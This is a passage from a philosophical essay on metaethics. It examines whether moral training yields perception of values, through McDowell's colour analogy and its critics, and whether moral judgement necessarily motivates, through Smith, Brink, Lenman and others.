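2. Values stand to a trained moral sensibility much as colours stand to eyesight.
3. So values can be real as well, and someone who acquires the sensibility can perceive them.
4. So a person who doubts that anything is cruel may only lack training.

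The conclusion fits Theo, the outsider with the notebook, better than it fits the trained sceptic. Theo resembles a colour-blind man who suspects that others invent the difference between red and green. The trained sceptic is more like a woman who sees colours perfectly well and sorts tomatoes without error, but says she doubts that any of them are red. More training won't help her, but if the comparison holds, her doubt about cruelty looks as idle as doubt about whether tomatoes are red.

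Not everyone accepts that colours are dispositions to produce experiences. Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, argue that this view often seems plausible because of a mistaken picture of perception. If they are right, colours may still be real, but McDowell will need another example of a real property that we can understand only through experience.

It matters more to the sceptic that McDowell takes the comparison to establish so little. At the colloquium with Kipf and Köhler, he said that he had meant it to remove one obstacle, the thought that moral judgements can't be true because truth is objective and they are subjective. He had never meant it as a basis for moral realism. Colour judgements are subjective in the same way, and some of them are true. This supports the claim that values *can* be real, but it gives us no reason to think that a trained person in fact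 perceives any. An error theorist has to resist even the weaker claim, or find another reason for her theory. A sceptic who merely suspends judgement can accept that claim without changing her position.

### Causing a response and meriting one

A ripe tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight, and we don't ask whether it deserves to look that way. But a remark isn't cruel merely because it upsets most people who hear it, since they may be touchy or the truth may be upsetting. McDowell concedes that this is a difference between values and colours. Patkowski (2014), in *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?*, quotes McDowell's claim, from his 1985 paper, that a virtue doesn't merely elicit the appropriate attitude but is "such as to merit it". A thing merits a response if the response is fitting, meaning that there are good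 reasons to have it.

Premise 2 depends on this clause. Someone who sees a remark as *meriting* indignation sees it as calling for a feeling, but seeing that a tomato is red does not involve seeing it as calling for anything. The comparison with colour therefore does not by itself support the claim that trained people see cases as calling for action or feeling. McDowell's view supports premise 2 only where it treats values as unlike colours.

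The clause also helps McDowell with some objections that Blackburn raised in *Errors and the Phenomenology of Value* (1985). Blackburn observed that if our eyes changed so that everything blue came to look red, we could reasonably say that the world no longer contained blue things. But if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, it would still be impermissible, and people would have got worse. Elijah Millgram makes fun of the comparison in a short poem, and in *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* he imagines a high-tech paintbrush that could intervene between an evil deed and the people looking at it, so that the deed became good. McDowell can answer that the animals would still merit our concern and the deed our horror, whatever anybody felt.

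Other differences on Blackburn's list are harder to deal with. Physiologists can explain how our eyes detect colour and can often find the fault when someone's colour vision fails, but nobody has found anything similar for wrongness. McDowell agrees that there is no moral sense organ, and he criticises philosophers who offer only a vague comparison between moral knowledge and the senses. He wants to explain moral knowledge as responsiveness to reasons. That is sensible, but it means we can't check a moral judge as an optician checks eyesight, because we have to ask whether she responds to *good* reasons.

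Crispin Wright's criticism, which Patkowski discusses, concerns the same difficulty. We can say which conditions are good for judging colour, such as daylight and normal eyesight, without first deciding which things are red. But to say what makes someone a good judge of cruelty, we would probably have to mention that she isn't callous or sentimental, and we can't tell whether she has either fault without some view about which acts are cruel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* reports that, on Wright's account, moral values are neither primary nor secondary qualities.

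McDowell says that values and colours can differ in other respects, provided they are alike in the one respect he needs. This is a fair answer to Mackie, but López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, sees a dilemma in McDowell's position. On one reading, it vindicates realism about values but fails to answer Mackie, and on the other, it answers Mackie but puts realism at risk. The merit clause suggests how the dilemma might arise. If values only need to *elicit* our responses, they are no more mysterious than colours, but it is unclear why anyone should respect them. If they merit our responses, they have the authority we expect of values, but this is the authority that Mackie found so strange.

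### Jokes that stop being funny

Millgram also has an objection about repetition, which McCauley reports and tries to answer. A joke that makes us laugh the first time may no longer amuse us at the hundredth telling, and we might then say that it isn't funny any more. Human responses generally weaken with familiarity, so by the hundredth holocaust people would be indifferent. If evil also depends on our responses, it would apparently follow that the hundredth holocaust was hardly evil at all. Millgram thinks the sensibility theorist would even have to call the indifference appropriate.

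McCauley replies that the theorists offer only an analogy and don't think of moral responses as simple reactions. They are interested in how a virtuous person responds, and he says her horror won't fade as long as her moral sensibility remains intact. He adds that complex moral situations never repeat themselves the way knock-knock jokes do.

The point about repetition is weak, because responses can fade when events are merely similar. People who read about one famine after another tend to feel less, although no two famines are the same. The appeal to the virtuous person is better, but "intact" may just mean "still horrified", in which case McCauley has told us nothing about whether real people's horror lasts. The merit clause gives the theorist a better answer: the hundredth holocaust merits as much horror as the first, even if nobody still feels any. According to McCauley, Millgram expects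 a move like this and thinks he can repeat his objection, presumably because our sense of what merits horror may fade too. It may well, but then we should say that people have become callous, as we should if they all stopped caring about animals.

This answer is good enough for those of us who make moral judgements, but the trained sceptic can't use it, since to call people callous is to judge them. She can still learn from the objection that felt responses and moral beliefs don't always occur together. After twenty years in a casualty department, a nurse may feel nothing when a child screams and still be certain that the child's pain is bad. This raises the question of whether someone could also keep the feeling after losing the belief.

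### Two equal lines

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line looks longer than the other. Väyrynen (2017) points out in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that it still looks longer to people who know the lines are equal. The trained sceptic can say that cruelty is like this for her. The bed-wetting story strikes her as cruel, as it strikes everyone else, but she does not believe that it was cruel.

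McDowell can't object that this is impossible, because his own view allows that something can strike a person as morally required while she doubts that it is. Kipf and Köhler asked him how anyone could come to question a moral requirement, if virtuous people experience such requirements as orders they have no choice but to obey. He replied that an appearance can include a "must" and still be an illusion. A mathematician may feel compelled by a supposed proof, and then find on reflection that it doesn't compel anybody.

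He might say instead that the sceptic has no way to check her moral appearances. We disbelieve our eyes about the two lines because we can measure them, and the mathematician finds the flaw in the proof by doing more mathematics. In both cases, we correct one judgement by relying on others of the same general kind. The sceptic distrusts all her moral appearances at once, so she can't use some of them to correct the rest.

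But people do sometimes distrust a whole class of appearances without correcting them one by one. A man with tinnitus hears ringing all day but doesn't believe anything is ringing. He has a general explanation of why he would hear ringing even if nothing were ringing. The sceptic needs a similar explanation of her moral appearances to be justified in her disbelief, but not merely to lack moral belief, since people can fail to believe things for poor reasons or for none.

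The sceptic's reply therefore succeeds. If "seeing" a story as cruel means that it strikes one as cruel, then premise 3 is not true of everyone, because someone can see the story as cruel without believing that it is. A defender could use "see" only for successful perception, so that nobody sees cruelty unless it is there. Seeing would then bring knowledge, as McDowell claimed about the kind person, but we couldn't say that the sceptic sees cruelty until we had settled whether there is any. The defender might also argue that someone who constantly relies on her moral appearances believes them, even if she denies it. Whether that is right depends on what we count as belief.

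### Omens and witches

The sceptic might explain this more generally by saying that training can produce appearances whether or not they are appearances of anything real. Suppose that a girl grows up in a family of augurs. They show her which flights of birds are bad signs, correct her mistakes, and discuss why a crow on the left is worse at dusk. By fifteen she doesn't have to think about it. She sees the crow, feels cold, and wants her brother to put off his journey. She can judge new cases, and the older augurs agree with her. She therefore has everything we took as signs of a trained sensibility, even though no crow has ever foretold a death.

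McDowell himself gave a similar example at the colloquium with Kipf and Köhler. He described someone who used to experience certain women as witches, was disillusioned by the Salem witch trials, and now reproached himself for having seen the women that way. McDowell also accepted that a vice is as much second nature as a virtue, where second nature is what a person or an animal has acquired through something like training. A bully, for example, has learned to see a nervous newcomer as an invitation. Kindness is therefore a way of getting things right because of the particular way of seeing situations that people acquire, not because they acquire it by training.

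So the sensibility theorist can't conclude that a person perceives something just because she has been trained. To tell whether she does, we have to ask whether the judgements her training produces are any good. McDowell accepts this and thinks we can ask that question only from within some outlook of our own. He borrows Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship while afloat in it. Similarly, we rely on most of our moral judgements while we examine some of them, and over time we may replace many.

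McDowell can add that augury fails when people test it, since augurs make predictions and anybody can record how many travellers came home. Moral judgements mostly don't predict anything of that kind, so the sceptic has not shown that they fail as augury does, but they can't pass such a test either. The example of augury shows that something can seem obvious to well-trained people when there is nothing there, but it leaves open whether this is true of cruelty.

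Omens threaten premise 3 less directly than they seem to. The premise doesn't require the beliefs to be true, and a girl who lives among augurs surely believes that the crow is a bad sign. The threat is more direct if, ten years later, she has studied the records and thinks augury is nonsense, but a crow at dusk still makes her feel cold and still looks like a warning. She would then have kept the way of seeing without the belief. McDowell's witch-hunter helps the sceptic less here, because he used to experience the women as witches and apparently no longer does.

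### Does anything merit a response?

The sceptic can grant that the father's story causes indignation in people with our upbringing. McDowell says that it merits indignation, and the sceptic replies that this is just the sort of claim she doesn't believe. If we point out that the father humiliated the boy to entertain guests, she will agree that he did, and ask why that merits anything.

McDowell's main example in the 1985 paper is fear. We can't identify dangerous things just by finding out what frightens people, because some people are terrified of harmless spiders and relaxed beside an unguarded saw. But we make sense of fear by treating it as a response to danger, which merits it, and we could hardly do this while maintaining that nothing is worth fearing. We could then describe only the causes of fear, and couldn't distinguish a sensible fear of the saw from a phobia. McDowell thinks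 the same is true of values, and that we can't make sense of indignation as something people might have reason to feel if we insist that nothing ever merits it.

This is a challenge for the sceptic. She thinks that cliff paths can be dangerous, so she already accepts that things can merit responses, and she has to say why fear of a cliff differs from indignation at a father. She can reasonably answer that we can explain the path's danger as the chance of falling and breaking bones, which merits fear in someone who, like her, wants to stay alive and unhurt. The father's story is supposed to merit indignation whatever one wants, even from a guest who enjoyed it and doesn't care about the boy. So she can accept the account of fear and still find moral merit puzzling. She has to give up explaining our indignation in a way that shows it to be reasonable, but she never claimed that it was reasonable.

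McDowell would also question her right to demand an argument from outside moral thinking. Blackburn had complained that philosophers who defend moral truth from within moral thinking avoid the obvious task of explaining how it fits into what we otherwise know about the world. McDowell answers that we have no position outside all our ways of thinking from which to decide what could be a fact. He finds it plausible that a scientific description of the world would leave out values and jokes, but he sees no reason to assume that it would include every fact. He welcomes explanations of why we teach children morality, such as that it helps people cooperate, but these explanations needn't start from a world in which nothing is valuable.

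McDowell doesn't think this settles the matter in favour of morality. He discusses Alasdair MacIntyre's suggestion in *After Virtue* (1981) that modern people have lost the means to distinguish giving someone moral reasons from manipulating him. If MacIntyre is right, no moral claim of ours can be true in any serious sense, and McDowell says we can find out whether this is so only by looking at the moral concepts we still have. When he discusses humour, he warns that in ranking some people's taste above others' we may be conferring a "bogus objectivity" on our own.

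This seems to succeed as a defence. People who believe that the story was cruel needn't give up that belief just because they can't prove it to someone who accepts no moral claims. They also couldn't prove that eyesight is reliable to someone who accepted nothing that anyone had ever seen. But an augur could defend his beliefs in the same way until somebody checked the records of his predictions. The reply also gives the sceptic no reason to adopt a belief she lacks, since if there is no neutral standpoint, neither side can argue from one to persuade the other.

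It is also odd to accuse her of standing outside, since she is fully competent to carry out all the internal criticism McDowell recommends. She notices when a judgement about the son conflicts with one about the daughter, and she revises the one we would revise. If she follows every reason we would give and reaches the same conclusion, it is not obvious what she is holding back when she says she doesn't believe it.

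### Moral perception as habitual inference

In Gilbert Harman's often-quoted example of moral perception, you come round a corner and find some young hoodlums pouring petrol over a cat and setting it alight. Harman said that you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Väyrynen accepts that it strikes people as wrong but doubts that they perceive the wrongness. He allows, for the sake of argument, that we can perceive more than shapes and colours, and perhaps even that something is a pine tree. He argues against the claim that perceptual experience can represent moral properties, and mainly discusses thin ones such as being bad.

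The best argument for this claim starts from a contrast between two imaginary witnesses. Norma is horrified by what is happening to the cat, and it strikes her immediately as bad. Alex shares her moral outlook but can't feel empathy. He recognises from the noise and the thrashing that the cat is in distress, applies the norms he has learned, and works out that the act is bad. Norma's experience is clearly different from Alex's. A defender of moral perception says Norma perceives the badness and Alex doesn't.

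Väyrynen prefers to say that both of them infer it, Norma quickly and out of habit. Her moral beliefs have shaped her emotions over the years, so when she sees the burning cat, the judgement and the horror come together and feel like a single experience. He compares her with a trained physicist, Marie, who looks at a trail in a cloud chamber and "just sees" a proton go by. Marie doesn't consciously reason from the trail to the proton, as a beginner would, but few people would conclude that she visually experiences protons. More plausibly, her training has made the inference automatic.

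He supports this by noting that we respond in much the same way when we aren't perceiving the event. Something can strike us as terrible when we see a photograph of a destitute child, read about someone pushing a man off a footbridge, or imagine a hit-and-run. We appear to use the same ability in all these cases. If we explained our response to the burning cat by moral perception, we would need a further ability to explain our response to the footbridge, whereas habitual inference explains both. This is an argument from simplicity, so it isn't conclusive. The footbridge case is still strong evidence, because when we read about it there is no badness in front of us to perceive.

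This isn't a serious problem for McDowell. When he talks about seeing what a situation requires, he doesn't mean that our eyes are sensitive to values, and Väyrynen sets aside whether a virtuous person has some broader kind of sensitivity. But the proposal weakens the comparison with colour. A person can see that a tomato is red without any previous beliefs about tomatoes. If Väyrynen is right, Norma's experience of the cat depends on moral beliefs she already held, so it gives them little independent support.

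Alex also matters to the training argument, because he would be a counterexample to premise 1 if he could keep up with Norma in new cases. But Väyrynen says only that Alex can learn and apply moral norms, and the case of the cat takes little skill. Alex would probably do worse with the slow dentist.

Väyrynen's proposal might seem to support premise 3 of the training argument. If the story strikes people as cruel because they already have moral beliefs, then it seems that anyone it strikes this way must have some. The trained sceptic's wincing would therefore show that she has moral beliefs. This defence of the premise would be simpler than McDowell's, and it would work even if nothing had ever been cruel, since a false belief can guide an inference as well as a true one.

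However, Väyrynen says that the state such an inference produces "needn't be a full-blown belief". He imagines a utilitarian who is convinced that burning this cat will do more good than harm, but who still can't help representing it as wrong. He also discusses a man who still feels disgust at gay couples long after deciding that there is nothing immoral about them. Väyrynen attributes how things now strike the man mainly to his disgust rather than to his moral beliefs. If that can happen with one kind of response, a sceptic may have a whole set of responses that she acquired through her parents' beliefs and that her own beliefs no longer support.

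The sceptic's habit needn't have started from her own beliefs, either. A historian of chemistry might spend so long with eighteenth-century laboratory notes that when she sees a candle go out in a closed jar, her first thought is that the air is full of phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She would have learned to infer this quickly from a theory she knows thoroughly but doesn't believe. In the same way, the sceptic could infer that the story was cruel from her knowledge of what we count as cruel, and her verdict would be as immediate as ours. But full competence also requires the sceptic to have the feelings, and the historian is unlikely to feel much about phlogiston.

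So the proposal supports the training argument for most people but leaves the trained sceptic's case open. Väyrynen's remark about vegetarians provides some evidence against her. He says that many people who used to regard eating meat as perfectly acceptable, and no longer do, have found that instances of it now strike them differently, though he admits that this is anecdotal. But if moral appearances usually change when beliefs do, the sceptic needs to explain why everything still looks to her exactly as it did when she was a child who held moral beliefs.

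## Does moral judgement bring motivation?

Suppose the trained sceptic is wrong about herself, and does believe that the father's bed-wetting story was cruel and that she ought to change the subject before he tells another. According to premise 4 of the training argument, this belief will give her some inclination to speak, even if she keeps quiet because she is shy or wants him to invite her again. If premise 4 is false, she could hold the belief without any such inclination, and someone with a complete list of her moral beliefs might still not know what she cares about.

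### Internalism and externalism

Hardly anyone thinks that people always do what they judge they ought to do. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, therefore rejects the view that a moral judgement is enough to make someone act, and defends the more modest view that it brings some motivation, which other motives may defeat. Other internalists add conditions. The main positions are these:

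- Unconditional internalism: necessarily, if someone judges that she morally ought to do something, she has some motivation to do it.
- Internalism conditional on rationality: necessarily, if someone judges that she morally ought to do something, then either she has some motivation to do it or she is practically irrational.
- Internalism conditional on normal psychology: necessarily, if a psychologically normal person judges that she morally ought to do something, she has some motivation to do it.
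- Community internalism: necessarily, if someone makes moral judgements, she belongs to a community, or takes her moral concepts from one, in which such judgements generally motivate people.
- Externalism: a moral judgement motivates only with the help of a separate desire, and a rational and psychologically normal person could make the judgement and lack the desire.

An externalist has to reject both the unconditional thesis and the conditional ones, but she could accept community internalism, which allows individuals to be unmoved by their moral judgements.

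Michael Smith defended the version about rationality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Strandberg's *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (2024) lists weakness of will, depression, apathy, addiction and compulsion among the kinds of irrationality Smith had in mind. A depressed woman may be certain that she ought to ring her sister and yet feel no motivation to do so. Smith can accept this description, but an unconditional internalist has to say either that she doesn't really make the judgement or that some trace of motivation remains. Lenman expects that she at least *wants* to want to ring, which he counts as a desire. If she lacks even that, he classes her as an amoralist. His broad notion of desire makes unconditional internalism easier to defend but less informative, because a person who merely wishes she cared then counts as motivated.

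The conditional theses risk being empty. Lillehammer (1997) points out in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* that even an externalist agrees that moral judgements motivate people except when they don't. To say more, an internalist has to explain what makes an unmoved person irrational or abnormal, apart from her being unmoved.

Smith explains the link by saying that to believe an act is right is, roughly, to believe that we would all want to do it if we were fully rational, meaning well informed and with desires that fit together. Suppose a man believes he would want to keep his promise if he were fully rational, but has no desire to keep it. His desires then don't match what he thinks they would be if he were fully rational. Strandberg quotes Smith's comparison of such a man with someone who has both the belief and the desire, and whose state of mind is plainly more coherent. This account lets Smith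 keep the Humean theory of motivation, because the belief doesn't motivate anyone by itself, and a rational person who has the belief also has the desire.

*The Refined Moral Problem* (Smith 2023) calls the link between such beliefs and desires a "wide-scope" rational requirement, meaning one that applies to a combination of attitudes. If a man intends to catch the 8.15 and believes that it no longer runs, he is incoherent, but he can fix this by giving up either the intention or the belief. Similarly, someone who has a moral belief without the matching desire can become coherent by acquiring the desire or dropping the belief.

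This helps with one of Lillehammer's objections. He imagines someone who comes to think that morality requires drowning all disabled babies at birth, and he denies that this person would be irrational if the judgement didn't motivate him. Smith can agree that the person shouldn't acquire the motive. The person's attitudes still don't fit together, and he should make them fit by abandoning the judgement.

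### Brink's amoralist

David Brink argued in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989) that internalism is false because amoralists are possible. We can apparently imagine someone who knows what morality requires and doesn't care. Brink thought that such people exist, and psychopaths are usually suggested as examples.

Many everyday examples of people acting against their moral judgements don't show that those judgements fail to motivate them. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* mentions a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt an overweight classmate, and two colleagues who eagerly begin an affair that they believe is wrong. But the bully may feel some reluctance that his enjoyment outweighs. Lenman adds that a moral judgement can motivate people in many ways. A woman who thinks swearing is wrong may swear all day and still tell her children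 not to, or vote for the No Swearing Party. A counterexample to unconditional internalism must be someone whom the judgement doesn't motivate in any of these ways.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir described a better candidate, a cynic called Patrick, whose case Bromwich quotes. Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger who is being persecuted for his politics. She asks Patrick to help another such stranger, which he could do at no apparent risk. Patrick wearily says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. When she tells him that helping is his moral obligation, he readily agrees but still can't be bothered. He says this is because he doesn't care about such things, not because of the effort. Later he shows no sign of regret.

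An internalist can say that Patrick doesn't sincerely agree with Virginia, or that he has some motivation to help but a stronger motive not to. An externalist can say that he sincerely agrees but has no motivation to help. Svavarsdóttir argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever rules out a reasonable explanation in advance, and that only internalists do this, because they must hold that the externalist's explanation could never be correct.

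Bromwich replies by inventing Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. This time the externalist rules out an explanation, because he can't accept that Patricia's judgement necessarily motivated her. Bromwich concludes that the burden of proof depends on which example we choose.

She is right that each side rejects the other's account of what must happen, but the two cases aren't quite alike. The externalist accepts everything Patricia would say about herself and disagrees only about why she was moved, whereas the internalist has to say that Patrick is wrong or insincere about his own state of mind. We usually take people's word about what they think and care about unless we have reason to doubt it. So Patrick's case doesn't refute internalism, but internalists do have to explain why we shouldn't believe him.

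### What Patrick might mean

Hare answered that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, like the criminal who tells the judge that what he did was "wrong". On this reading, Patrick agrees only that people generally regard helping the stranger as an obligation. Brink objected that this does not take the amoralist seriously enough. Lenman thinks it does, because it explains him. If this explains the apparent amoralists we meet, we need not suppose that anyone makes genuine moral judgements and remains unmoved. Insisting that we can at least conceive of an amoralist does not help, because the two sides disagree about whether we really can.

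One objection is that an amoralist need not agree with everybody else. Patrick might say that people are wrong to admire loyalty so much, and he can't mean that they don't admire it. Lenman compares him with an atheist who thinks he understands Scripture better than believers do, and who may even be right. Similarly, Patrick may be telling us what our moral code implies when applied consistently. Lenman admits that this explains only fairly modest disagreements. Someone can believe that the gods are malevolent, but he can't sensibly offer this as an interpretation of St Paul.

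Hare's reading suits the trained sceptic very well, because it is close to her own account, which is that she gives the verdicts people with our training would give and has no opinion on whether those verdicts are correct. It suits Patrick less well. If we ask him whether helping is only what others *call* right, he may answer that it really is right and he doesn't care. To maintain that he is speaking in inverted commas, we have to overrule him, and we need a reason for that besides wanting to save internalism.

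Lenman offers a reason in the form of a challenge. If a belief that something is good has no effect on what a person wants, how does she differ from someone who lacks the belief? He considers several answers that an externalist might give:

- "Good" simply means having some natural property, such as producing happiness. It is then easy to see how a person could believe that something is good and not care. But the word "good" becomes superfluous, and Lenman doubts that this is what people have been so interested in.
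- Goodness is the same property as producing happiness, but the words differ in meaning, as "water" and "H₂O" do. In that case the externalist still has to say what we mean when we call something good.
- Goodness is a further property that no natural description captures. Lenman thinks that this makes the claim irrefutable only because it tells us almost nothing.

Externalists can say more than Lenman allows. Patrick's belief might show in how he reasons, even if it never affects what he wants. He infers that an official who turned the stranger away acted wrongly, and that Virginia deserves praise. He would change his mind if he learned that the stranger was wanted for murder. Somebody with no view about the stranger would do none of this. Most of us have many beliefs like this. Few people have wanted anything different since learning that Neptune has rings, but we can tell that they believe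 it from what they say and what they infer.

However, the trained sceptic makes all the same inferences as Patrick. Suppose she is unmoved too. The externalist can explain how Patrick differs from someone who has never thought about the matter, but not how he differs from the sceptic. If he has moral beliefs and she has none, the difference must lie in something other than their motives or how they reason about cases. Lenman's challenge is therefore hardest to meet when two people are equally competent and equally indifferent, but only one claims to believe what they say.

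### The comparison with colour words

In the third chapter of *The Moral Problem*, Smith compares the amoralist to a person blind from birth who applies colour words reliably. She might have a device on her skin that lets her feel what kind of light a surface reflects. She calls ripe tomatoes red and cucumbers green, and the same properties explain her use of the words and ours.

Philosophers disagree about whether she has colour concepts. Some think that reliable use is enough, while others think that nobody fully masters the word "red" without being able to have the visual experience of red in suitable conditions. Her reliability can't settle this, because both sides accept it. Similarly, Smith thinks that an amoralist's accuracy with moral words doesn't prove that she has mastered them, because mastery may also require being moved in suitable conditions. His own view, which Bromwich quotes,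 is that amoralists at best "try to make moral judgements but fail".

The comparison shows that reliability alone doesn't establish mastery, but it gives less support to the claim that amoralists fail to make moral judgements. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues tested 20 people who had been blind from birth and 19 sighted people on several kinds of knowledge about colour. The blind people had acquired a rich understanding of colour through language alone, which went beyond facts such as that bananas are yellow. Perhaps they still lack something that sighted people have. But it would be odd to say that a blind man only *tries* to believe that bananas are yellow, since he both believes and knows it. An amoralist who lacks part of our understanding of "wrong" might likewise believe that cruelty is wrong.

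Bromwich supports the internalist with an example from Tyler Burge. Albert speaks good English and can pick out sofas as well as anyone. But he has come to think that sofas are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse if somebody sat on them, and that people who remember sitting on one are usually deluded. Bromwich concludes that Albert can apply the word "sofa" correctly without understanding it. So when externalists point out that amoralists apply "wrong" correctly, this doesn't show that amoralists understand what they are saying, as they must to make genuine moral judgements.

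Albert is a good example of the gap between applying a word and understanding it, but he also seems to have beliefs about sofas. If he didn't, his peculiar theory wouldn't be about them. His misunderstanding also shows as soon as he talks about them, whereas Patrick says nothing odd about obligation. Bromwich acknowledges this difference, but answers that an internalist can use some other theory to explain why Patrick's lack of motivation matters. A non-cognitivist, for example, can say that Patrick lacks the attitude that constitutes moral judgement. This answer is legitimate, but it makes internalism depend on the other theory, so internalism can't be used to support that theory.

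### A planet of moral scientists

One of Lenman's arguments against externalism is a story about a planet called Amorality. Its inhabitants are much better than we are at finding out what is right and wrong. Their universities have morality departments, where scientists detect and record the moral facts. Everyone finds the results interesting, as we might find a result in astrophysics, but nobody's desires or actions ever change because of them. Lenman thinks the story is preposterous, and that it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

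He explains what is wrong with it by returning to inverted commas. A few people can use "good" to mean "what others call good", but this can't be how everyone uses it. If it were, each person would be talking about what others think others think is good, and so on without end. Lenman compares this with a competition in which entrants rank photographs of women by beauty, and the winning order is the one that most entrants choose. Entrants can play because they have another use for the word "beauty". If everyone only ever used it to guess each other's guesses, they would have no idea how to begin.

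Brink could reply by appealing to his view that moral beliefs motivate people because of what morality requires and what human beings are like. If moral goodness is closely connected to human flourishing, for instance, then creatures who knew what was morally good and didn't care would be very unlike us, which would explain why we find them hard to imagine. Lenman answers that a single human amoralist would then be just as hard to imagine, and Brink needs such a person to be possible. An externalist therefore has to explain why a whole planet of amoralists seems absurd when a single amoralist doesn't.

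Community internalism provides such an explanation. In Hilary Putnam's example, a man who can't tell an elm from a beech can still have beliefs about elms because other people in his community can tell them apart. If nobody had ever been able to, the word "elm" would have no such meaning for him to borrow. An amoralist may similarly borrow the concept of wrongness from people it motivates, but a planet of amoralists would have nobody to borrow it from. Lenman, who defends unconditional internalism, doesn't consider this possibility, but his story fits it just as well. The story is good evidence that moral judgement depends on someone being motivated, but it doesn't show that every judge has to be.

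The same goes for Lenman's parallel story about food. The scientists of Amorality don't eat, but they investigate a property that happens to belong to all and only the things we find delicious. Lenman denies that they are judging what is delicious, since they can't know that these things are yummy, and that seems right. But a chef who has lost her sense of smell and no longer enjoys any food can surely believe that tonight's soup is delicious, from the recipe and her customers' faces. Unlike the scientists, she once enjoyed food and lives among people who still do. A sceptic whose parents brought her up to judge as they do is more like the chef.

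### When people change their minds

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from a claim both sides accept, that the motives of good and strong-willed people reliably follow their moral judgements. In his example, which Lillehammer retells, a man has always voted for the libertarian party because he thought it was right to. A friend convinces him that he ought to vote for the social democrats, and he becomes motivated to do that instead. Why does his motivation change?

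Internalists can easily explain this, because they think a rational person who judges that he ought to vote for the social democrats will be motivated to do so. Externalists think the new judgement can't motivate him without a separate desire. That can't be his old desire to vote for the libertarians, and Smith argues that the only plausible candidate is a standing desire to do whatever is right.

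Philosophers describe this as a desire to do what is right, read *de dicto*. A map collector wants the oldest map in the shop *de dicto* if she wants whichever map turns out to be the oldest. She wants it *de re* if she has fallen in love with the map by the door, which happens to be the oldest. Smith thinks that good people want to do right *de re*, meaning that they care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends. He thinks something would be wrong with a man who saved his wife from danger only because he wanted to do the right thing and had worked out that saving her was right. Smith calls this concern for rightness a fetish and argues that externalists have to attribute it to every good person.

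Lillehammer thinks that wanting to do what is right, whatever it is, is often nothing to be ashamed of. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets a charming man at a party. She doesn't care about her husband's feelings at the moment, but her desire to do the right thing stops her from having an affair. A father discovers that his son is a murderer who will go to the gas chamber if anyone informs the police. He informs them because he judges that he ought to. We would hardly think better of him if he had directly wanted to send his son to his death. And when a person comes to believe that morality demands he sacrifice everything he has, we may forgive him if his immediate motive is only a general wish to do right.

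These examples convincingly show that a concern for rightness as such can be part of a good character. They don't show that it could be the whole of one, so Smith can still object to a person who has no other moral motive. Lillehammer answers that externalists needn't describe good people this way. People can come to care directly about others through upbringing or experience, as when the horrors of war change someone who used to place little value on human life. A moral belief may also directly cause a new desire. Externalists only deny that it must do so in every rational person.

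Tenenbaum, in *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge*, explains in more detail how the two kinds of concern might work together. In the paper's example, Mary cares directly about honesty and about her friends' feelings. She used to think that one should always tell the truth, and was about to tell Larry that his poetry is juvenile. Her friends persuade her that sparing his feelings matters more, so she tells him that it is deep and inspiring. She cared about both things before and after the conversation, but her desire to do what is morally best first strengthened her motivation to be honest, and then her motivation to be kind. Her affection for Larry need not derive from a desire to do what is right.

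This works less well when someone comes to value something entirely new. In Tenenbaum's example, Jane becomes convinced that patriotism is a virtue, though she has never felt any loyalty to her country. At first she may be able to act patriotically only out of a desire to do right. Tenenbaum doubts that we expect anything else, even of a virtuous person. An argument does seem unlikely to make her love her country right away.

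So externalists can explain why good people's motives follow their judgements, and Smith's argument doesn't refute them. Even if it did, it would be of limited use to the training argument, because it is about good and strong-willed people. Lillehammer suggests that we may simply not call people good and strong-willed unless their motives follow their moral judgements. If so, we can infer nothing about Patrick, whom nobody calls good, from how reliably these people's motives follow their judgements.

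### Smith's second thoughts

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reconsiders the book he published thirty years earlier. He still thinks that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected in some way, and that the connection depends on what it is rational to desire. But he now thinks he failed to show that anything is in fact right or desirable.

His analysis implied that an act is right only if all fully rational people would want us to do it. In 1994 he hoped that people who reasoned well about ethics would gradually come to agree and want the same things. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully examine and reject each other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, and the other a contractualist, who wants people to follow principles that everyone could accept. At least one of them must have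 started from bad premises. But we couldn't say which without already knowing what is desirable, and agreement between good reasoners was supposed to establish that.

Smith has since offered a different argument. He argues that what it is to be an agent sets the standard for being a good one, as it does for parasites, and that an ideal agent would reliably do what it has reason to do. It could do this most reliably in a world where every agent wanted all the others to have the abilities they need and didn't want to interfere with them. He concludes that every agent has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else it wants. This argument is ambitious, and it may not show why an agent who can dominate everyone else should aspire to that kind of reliability.

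The failure of the older argument damages premise 4 less than one might expect, because Smith's claim that moral belief brings motivation in rational people never depended on the belief being true. If I believe that I would want to keep my promise if I were fully rational, but I have no wish to keep it, then I am being incoherent, even if fully rational people would in fact disagree about promises. Philosophers have criticised this part of his view too. Strandberg argues that Smith has not clearly shown, on his account of rationality as coherence, that moral judgements are both motivating and objective, and Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, also finds Smith's solution problematic.

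Another of Smith's concessions matters more here. In 1994 he held that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently from him must be wrong about their own concepts. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be "more diverse than I imagined". If so, a link with motivation could be part of what some people mean by "wrong" but not of what others mean. It would then be hard to maintain that Patrick must be trying and failing to make a moral judgement, since he might be making one with a slightly different concept.

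### From verdicts to values

All forms of internalism are claims about people who make moral judgements, but none of them specifies who those people are. Suppose every member of a club pays a subscription. We can't conclude that the man at the bar pays one, even if he knows all the club songs, because he may not be a member. If we find out that he has never paid, we should conclude that he isn't a member.

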